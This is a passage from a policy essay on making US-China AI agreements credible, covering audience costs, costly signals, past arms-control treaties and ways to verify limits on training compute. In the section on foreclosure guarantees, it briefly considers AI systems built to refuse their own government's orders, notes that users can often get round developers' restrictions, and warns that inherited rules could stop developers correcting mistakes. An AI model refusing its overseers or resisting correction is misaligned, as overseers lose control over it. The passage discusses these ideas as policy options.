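Most of this research is about threats, but an AI bargain also depends on promises of restraint. Jack Levy and colleagues compared the two in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They told some Americans about a president who threatened to intervene in a conflict and then stayed out, and others about one who promised to stay out and then intervened. The president lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out. Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concludes that audience costs can make assurances to other states credible.

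But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it appeared to benefit the United States. Many voters may never have wanted the promise, and some may reward a leader for breaking it, as when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 after campaigning against it. A president who secretly continued a forbidden AI programme could say that China would have done the same, and voters would have no easy way to check. The most likely objectors would be those who benefit from the agreement, such as companies that sell to China or citizens who fear uncontrolled AI. Whether a democracy has higher audience costs than an autocracy may therefore depend on the bargain.

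### Do good records come from easy promises?

Governments choose which agreements to join. If they sign mainly those they would have kept anyway, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that they would keep a demanding one. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have little temptation to break a shallow agreement, so nobody needs to enforce it. The gains from cheating are larger in a deep agreement, so the punishment must be larger too.

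Countries that join a treaty may already be inclined to comply with it, which can distort the evidence of the treaty's effect. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII, a rule that forbids most restrictions on payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a statistical model that also accounted for why countries accepted the rule, and concluded that most of the difference existed because these countries were already inclined to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, comparing countries that had been similar before some of them signed, and still found that signing made a difference. The two sides disagree about how much treaties constrain governments, but both accept that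 simply comparing countries that signed with those that didn't is misleading.

Comparing how often democracies and autocracies break their promises can be misleading, because the two may make different kinds of promises. Suppose that all governments break 5% of easy promises and 40% of hard ones, whatever their political system. If 80% of the promises that democracies make are easy, and only 50% of those that autocracies make, democracies will break 12% of their promises and autocracies 22.5%. Democracies would look almost twice as reliable without being any more willing to keep a hard promise. Elected leaders might well be this selective, because a leader who expects to be punished for breaking a promise has reason to promise less.

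Selection could also hide a real democratic advantage. If other states trusted democracies more, they might agree to deeper bargains with them, which would be harder to keep. To distinguish these possibilities, a study would need to compare equally demanding agreements, but that requires estimating what each government would have done without the agreement, which is difficult.

The 2024 statement by the United States and China on nuclear decisions was very shallow by this definition, and a pacing deal would be much deeper. Few agreements have required rivals to slow down a technology that each thought might decide its future security, so compliance with ordinary treaties is a poor guide to how either country would behave under such a deal.

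### Can a democracy bind itself?

A Chinese official considering an AI bargain needs to know whether the United States will keep its word after the next election, or after it has gained a large lead. In theory, a democracy should find it easier than an autocracy to show that it will. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (1993), a comparison of Japan and the United States, argues that domestic constraints can hold leaders to an agreement even when international pressure does not. Democratic politics should also make compliance easier to monitor, because foreign governments can read American laws, budgets and newspapers, and opposition politicians have reason to publicise a president's violations.

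American law only partly prevents a president from abandoning international commitments. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have claimed the power to leave treaties on their own. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against him by members of Congress. Congress can try to stop a president from leaving, as it did in 2023 when it passed a law forbidding withdrawal from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. An AI agreement with China would probably have far fewer supporters in Congress than NATO had. Existing AI arrangements are not treaties, so a president could leave them without relying on the disputed power to withdraw from treaties unilaterally.

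#### Showing restraint in advance

A large American lead in AI would make such promises harder to believe. To reassure rivals who might otherwise attack first, Patell and Guest begin with costly signals, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they impose a cost. Following the political scientist Kai Quek, they describe four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | Can its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
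|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds |

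Sunk and installment costs work poorly as signals here, because an aggressive government would pay them too. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 10 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that dominating its rival later would be worth another 50 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 to reassure the rival and an aggressive one up to 60, so the rival couldn't tell which it faced if it saw the United States spend 9. The other two kinds of signal can work because an aggressive government would lose something if it later attacked. A deposit of more than 50, forfeited if it attacked, would remove its reason to attack and cost a restrained government little.

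Growing American power, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, weakens every kind of signal. If AI makes domination worth 500 instead of 50, the deposit no longer deters anyone. Reputation may also lose its force, because other countries can punish a broken promise only if the state still needs something from them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a country could prosper with advanced AI without becoming a tyrant that the rest of the world hates. But they doubt it would be enough by itself.

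The type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change, is especially relevant to democracies because elections bring in new leaders. If a rival is certain of the current president's intentions but thinks each of the next three has a one-in-five chance of being aggressive, it should put the chance that at least one will be aggressive at about 49%. Regular diplomacy can help by providing newer evidence of what American leaders want, although private assurances prove little because leaders give up nothing by making them.

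#### Giving domestic institutions a larger role

Giving Congress more control over any first strike, as Patell and Guest suggest, would make it harder for one president to act alone. By a first strike they mean an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Successive administrations have avoided these limits by claiming that their operations were too small to count. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

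An attack that relied on AI might fall outside even a stricter law. One proposed bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike could end sooner and might not involve any members of the armed forces. A president could also order it as a covert action, and in extraordinary circumstances would have to tell only eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest propose closing such exceptions and tightening oversight of the most secret weapons programmes, but they warn that new rules for AI weapons might lead rivals to conclude that the United States is about to acquire them.

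These reforms would probably reassure a rival more about a reckless president than about a united country. Congress might approve an attack on an unpopular adversary, just as voters might forgive a broken promise to one. The reforms would also be of limited use in an ordinary AI bargain, where the likely violation is a secret training run or a sudden change in export rules. Congress would need oversight of the AI programme itself to deal with such violations.

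#### Removing the option to cheat

A state could instead try to make aggression impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyber-attacks. Or it might build systems that had these abilities but would refuse to use them against another country, even if the government ordered them to. A weaker step would be to write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. This would signal intent even if somebody could later remove the rule.

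The guarantee would face several obstacles. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to confirm that every powerful system it knew about was safe and that no others existed, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A system that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor without the same limits. A rule that each system had to pass on to the next might solve that last problem, but it could also leave developers unable to correct a dangerous mistake.

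Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. They also consider escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. AI chips are a promising candidate because the United States could place many of them in a country it does not control and continue to use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. The data centres planned for Abu Dhabi would put American chips where another government could seize them, but the Emirati authorities would have little reason to do so on China's behalf. A host would have to be independent enough of both sides to act, and strong enough to resist an American attempt to take the chips back.

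The size of the deposit would also be hard to set, because one large enough to restrain a much more powerful United States might be too large for Congress to accept today. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such limits on its sovereignty now, and they do not claim that it should. If a rival expected the American advantage to be temporary, the escrow might only need to last until the rival caught up.

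## How have security agreements with non-democratic states fared?

Many security agreements between the United States and non-democratic states have broken down, and the United States was sometimes the first to leave. American officials say the Soviet Union, Russia and China each secretly broke a promise, which Russia and China deny. Iran kept to the main limits of its 2015 nuclear deal until a year after the United States left. The table compares five well-documented agreements.

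| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Who broke or left it | How long cheating went unseen | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it | About 14 years before firm proof | Private pressure, then joint visits that broke down |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and intelligence | Russia broke it, by the American account, and the United States left in 2019 | About five years | Protests, sanctions, then withdrawal |
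| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 | No proven secret breach of the limits | Withheld data and revoked inspectors' visas |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Uranium enrichment and related work | Frequent inspections, cameras and electronic seals | The United States left in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | Iran announced its breaches | Sanctions, and later air strikes |
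| US-China cyber understanding (2015) | Hacking to steal business secrets for companies | No agreed checks | China broke it, by the American account | Unclear | Criminal charges and tariffs |

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but has no provision for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

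Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year but had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

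Firm proof that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, concludes that the treaty failed because it relied on states to report on themselves.

The lack of inspections may also have made cheating seem more reasonable. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the treaty gave Moscow no way to confirm that.

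The American and British governments first confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, about the Soviet biological weapons programme in private. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. The three countries agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, after Russia refused to open its military laboratories. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

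The treaty did not gain an inspection system later either. The United States rejected a proposed one in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information, as Wasil and colleagues note. A democracy's concern for commercial secrets therefore helped keep the ban difficult to verify.

### The missile treaty that worked for two decades

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger verification. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and lived beside one missile factory in each country to check what left it.

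Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014.

In 2018 American intelligence officials explained how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or in the air. The officials said Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher over distances well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

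Russia denied this, saying the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments accepted the American finding about Russia, but the United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources, so outsiders could not fully check the finding.

It is unclear whether longer inspections would have caught the missile. Inspectors had visited bases and factories that the two governments had declared, but the suspicious activity took place at a test range. Detection also accounted for only part of the delay before the United States left the treaty in August 2019, about 11 years after the first alleged test. In the earlier numerical example, with one-year periods, an agreement could survive a lag of at most six years.

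The response was slow partly because leaving the treaty would have done little to punish Russia and would have freed it to build openly the missiles it was accused of building in secret. By 2019 the Trump administration also wanted such missiles, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of them. Less than three weeks after leaving, the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty had banned.

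### New START and the end of nuclear limits

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries exchanged data, watched each other by satellite and carried out more than 300 inspections in the treaty's first nine years. Unlike START I, an earlier treaty, New START did not station inspectors permanently at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest the two countries may have dropped permanent inspections because of their cost and because they trusted each other more.

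Inspections under the New START treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension its text allowed. Relations then collapsed over Ukraine. Russia refused to let inspectors return in August 2022, and the following January the United States for the first time formally accused it of violating the treaty. A month later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

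Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections neither could fully check that the other did. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but could not confirm this. The uncertainty did less harm than it might have, because satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, and a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between arsenals of this size.

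As New START neared its end, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that he called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, and said he wanted a modernised one. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, objected that New START left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

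Nothing binding has replaced it. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible, but ruled out an informal extension, after reports that negotiators had discussed keeping the limits for six months. By August there was still no dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which blamed Washington for rejecting a workable arrangement in the hope of a better one. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

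Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time at Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that their statement set no timetable and mentioned no cuts. China argues that the United States and Russia should make large cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication channel between the three countries.

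### Iran before and after the American exit

In the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran complied.

The agency's findings shortly before the United States left are in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018):

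| Item | Limit | Finding, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, by weight of uranium | 202.8 kg | 109.5 kg |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | No higher than 3.67% |
| Centrifuges installed at the main plant, Natanz | 5,060 | No more than 5,060 |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 117.9 tonnes |

Centrifuges enrich uranium, and some heavy-water reactors produce plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily on request. Monitors measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals reported their status to the inspectors. The agency also visited every other site in Iran that it said it needed to see. These checks could not prove that Iran had no secret site, and the agency said it was still working on that question.

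Iran slightly exceeded the deal's limit on heavy water twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and then sent the excess abroad. The inspectors noticed both breaches, which suggests they would have caught a larger one at the sites they monitored.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. His administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran enough and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. He did not claim that Iran had exceeded the uranium limits. Iran initially stayed in the deal. Months after the American exit, inspectors still found it within the main limits, according to VOVWORLD's *IAEA says Iran is sticking to nuclear deal*.

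In May 2019 Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, announced that Iran would no longer observe the stockpile limit. He said Iran would also enrich uranium beyond the permitted level unless the remaining parties delivered the promised economic benefits within 60 days (Arms Control Association, *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*). On 1 July, the day Iran announced that it had exceeded the stockpile limit, inspectors verified that it had 205.0 kg of uranium, 2.2 kg over the limit (IAEA 2019).

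Iran's early breaches looked like an attempt to bargain. By August it was enriching uranium to 4.5%, and the United States Institute of Peace judged the steps reversible and too small to bring Iran much closer to a bomb. A year later, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA was still offering to reverse them if the other parties met their commitments. The breaches resembled the mild punishment that can, in theory, sustain an agreement, but they failed to bring back the United States, whose sanctions hurt Iran far more than the breaches hurt the United States.

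Iran stopped carrying out all its commitments under the nuclear deal in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's remaining cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium in May 2025 at 9,247.6 kg, about 45 times the old limit. Some of it was enriched to 60%, close to the level for weapons. The agency could still inspect the main enrichment plants, but it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. It said it would never be able to recover that knowledge, because returning inspectors could count the centrifuges they found but could not show that Iran had hidden none.

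In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a separate and older obligation. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in bombing nuclear sites. That September the United Nations reinstated resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and inspectors do not know where it is now.

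A second war began in February 2026, and inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason still kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. The bombing explains why access first stopped, but Iran had ended much of the monitoring four years earlier.

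### A promise about hacking

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi made a narrower promise in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They left out spying for national security, which both countries intended to continue. This exception made violations hard to prove, because stolen designs for a jet engine could help an air force as well as an aircraft manufacturer. The agreement also gave neither side a right to inspect the other's systems.

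FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces. He may also have wanted to avoid the sanctions that Washington was threatening when he made the promise.

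It is hard to say when the theft resumed, or whether it ever stopped. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. Some hacking may have moved from the army to more skilful civilian intelligence officers, who were harder to catch. In late 2018 an official at the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers that December. China denied the accusations. By then the United States had begun a trade war with China, partly over stolen technology, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking the promise.

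### What best explains the failures?

None of the United States' partners in the five agreements was a democracy, so their political systems do not explain why the outcomes differed. The differences within countries are more informative. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty while Biopreparat continued to develop biological weapons. Iran hid nuclear facilities until an opposition group exposed them in 2002, but under the same supreme leader it kept to the main limits of the 2015 deal for more than three years. Both governments complied better when inspectors were present.

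Inspections may not fully explain compliance, since Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and Iran was receiving sanctions relief. Governments may also accept thorough inspections mainly when they already intend to comply. But poor verification is the best explanation for how cheating stayed hidden, since the Soviet Union deceived other countries for longest under the treaty with no inspections. State secrecy makes cheating even harder to detect. Soviet journalists could not investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and it took a defector to reveal what a whistleblower in a democracy might have told a newspaper.

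Good verification did not keep agreements in force, however. Iran's deal had the most intrusive inspections of the five, but the United States withdrew while Iran was complying. When Iran later broke the limits, inspectors detected it quickly. Iran was then about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other governments had time to respond, but they could not agree on a response that would restore the deal.

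A change of government best explains the American exit from the Iran deal. Trump had campaigned against the agreement, which his predecessor signed and Congress never approved as a treaty. New START shows a similar pattern, since Joe Biden extended it within weeks of taking office and Trump later let its limits lapse. The INF Treaty fits less well, because Obama's administration had already accused Russia of cheating. None of the failures followed the arrival of a hostile new ruler in the non-democratic states. This matches the earlier finding that stable autocracies may give their partners some continuity, although their leaders still cheated on or suspended agreements.

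China's growing power helps explain why both missile treaties ended. Washington became less willing to accept limits shared only with Russia as China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. This differs from the standard commitment problem because the rising power had never joined either treaty. It is closer to the case discussed earlier, in which a third country keeps developing AI while two rivals hold back.

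The war in Ukraine explains Russia's suspension of New START better than any advantage Russia expected from building more warheads. Russia withdrew from inspections to protest about a dispute outside the treaty, as China has done with military talks. Ending the inspections also gave Russia more secrecy, so the protest did the United States at least some harm.

Five hand-picked cases are not enough to show which cause matters most. Famous failures are studied more than agreements that work quietly, and the cases overlap, since three involve Moscow and three ended while Trump was president. The United States is a party to all five, so they provide little evidence about how other democracies behave. They also exclude any cheating that nobody has discovered, which would make detection look faster than it is.

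### A wider test: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows comparison across many more countries. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found statistically that members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries with no interest in the bomb give up little by joining, which could explain the difference, but Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to adjust for this and the result held.

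*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the American research institute CSIS, gives two main reasons why supporters think the treaty might work. The first is that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing and make cheating less attractive. The second is that domestic politics can help hold governments to the treaty. The first reason applies to any kind of regime, but the second is probably weaker where citizens and courts cannot challenge the government. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it had worked secretly towards a bomb while still a member.

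Other statistical studies disagree about the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It also raises the question of whether statistics can measure the effect. Nearly every country has joined, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, all built nuclear weapons, but they may have stayed out because they wanted such weapons.

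The IAEA's board has formally found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. In each case the breach took place under a non-democratic government, which fits the common suspicion of such states. But the comparison makes democracies look more reliable than it should, because many of them could rely on American protection and had less need for a bomb. It also leaves out India and Israel, which were democracies when they developed nuclear weapons but did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had never joined it.

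## Can limits on computing power be checked inside a closed state?

In a closed state, the government controls the press and no independent court or regulator can challenge it. Such a state could still let foreign inspectors check a limit on computing power. Inspectors can already count chips. Finding out what the chips are doing without seeing secrets is much harder, and the equipment for that would probably take years to develop and install.

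### From declaring chips to checking their use

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model. In 2023, the Biden administration required American companies to report training runs above the same figure. About 29,000 H100 chips, each performing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, would reach the limit in 100 days.

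*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments could check a limit on computing power. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the most advanced AI development. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

Each state would begin by declaring every data centre that holds AI chips and registering who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in under a year, but filling it would be hard because millions of AI chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. A complete register would also include the chips smuggled into China, so Chinese companies would have to admit to holding them, and the US government might need to promise not to punish those that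 did.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the register. If 2% of the chips are missing, checking 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, but if only 0.2% are missing, it takes about 1,500. Between visits, cameras and jointly monitored exits would show whether anyone was moving chips out. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments could start inspections within a year and monitor exits within two. Chips might eventually report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in their replies limits how far away they can be, but this would take two to four years.

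Even a perfect check of declared sites would miss chips that a state never declared. Satellites can spot the construction of large data centres, and intelligence agencies can study power supplies or recruit informants. But a satellite image is unlikely to reveal whether a building contains AI chips, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but the site in the example is smaller than that. They prefer to track new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Officials could do this outside China for Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. For chips made in China, other governments would need access to the factories or would have to estimate their output.

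Finally, inspectors would check what the declared chips are doing. Each operator would keep a log of its computing jobs, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden run. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, which provide 17.5 billion chip-hours a year. A run at the limit takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 0.4% of that total. To rule out a violation from chip-hours alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of them. They could leave more time unexplained if they knew that the chips concerned could not work together.

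One way to verify a log is to repeat some of the work. When a job runs, the operator would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the program and data that does not reveal them. The operator could not later substitute different data without changing the string. Inspectors could then pick a few jobs and re-run parts of them in a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured. But both governments would have to trust that the data centre would not leak model weights, which might be among their most valuable secrets.

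Inspectors could also restrict communication between chips by requiring operators to divide them into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to the outside. Sending text answers to users takes little capacity, but training across pods requires them to exchange enormous sets of updates. Suppose a pod's outside connection carries 0.4 megabytes a second, enough for about 100,000 short pieces of text. Sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 58 days.

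Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments needed verification soon, because inspectors would need physical access, cameras and modified network equipment but would not have to see any code. But it would hinder permitted work such as generating video, and it would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with less communication.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They prefer network monitoring devices to new functions inside the chips. Older factories could make these devices, both governments could examine them, and installing them might take as little as several months. New chip functions would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

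The times below are Scher and Thiergart's for the first three steps and Harack and colleagues' for the last.

| Step | Possible now | Still to develop | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | A register of chips, owners and locations | A full inventory of chips already in use | Under one year for the register |
| Confirm the count | Visits, serial-number checks and cameras | Chips that securely report their location | Two to four years for location reports |
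| Watch for undeclared sites | Satellites and intelligence | Tracking of chips from factory to data centre | Under one year for satellites, but small sites may escape them |
| Check what chips are doing | Reviews of logs and code, with the operator's consent | Network monitors and a neutral data centre | Months for the first monitors, a few years for a full system |

Other experts are less confident. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for building useful verification into hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The more hopeful assessments are also not independent of each other, because Scher is one of Harack's co-authors and both men took part in the discussion behind the UN brief.

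Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement than Harack and colleagues, largely because they argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A closed state may refuse that access, and an agreement would then have to wait for the technology.

### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

A government may refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection that reveals enough to verify an agreement may also reveal enough to help the inspecting state attack or outbuild the inspected state.

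In their model, one state might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will comply if

**[p + (1 − p)m]B ≥ pG − c**

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring reveals it if it has not yet succeeded. B is the value of the rewards the state loses once its programme succeeds or comes to light. G is what the state would gain from a successful programme, and c is the cost of cheating for one period.

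If p, the programme's chance of success, is 10%, B is 8, G is 60 and c is 1, monitoring must have at least a 58% chance of revealing the programme. If p is 14% instead, the required chance rises to 91%. Programmes that succeed quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

A state can safely accept only so much monitoring, because beyond some point the inspecting government would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at 80%, the two states can make a deal in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

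Iraq shows how a refusal to admit inspectors can mislead other governments. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to visit his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons programmes but also protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

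Better-designed inspections can reduce the problem. Early in the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on narrower visits and, at a missile factory, a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Network monitors and a neutral data centre would serve the same purpose for AI.

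Coe and Vaynman studied Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off matters. It is harder to judge how often the trade-off was decisive, because officials who oppose a deal for other reasons can also say that inspections would expose secrets.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the trade-off to an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could request access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to limit its AI, but a state that expected a lasting lead would still have little reason to give its rival advance notice.

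Daley points out that AI could make the trade-off worse. Better analysis would help inspectors find violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. If governments responded by releasing less, domestic opponents could use the remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

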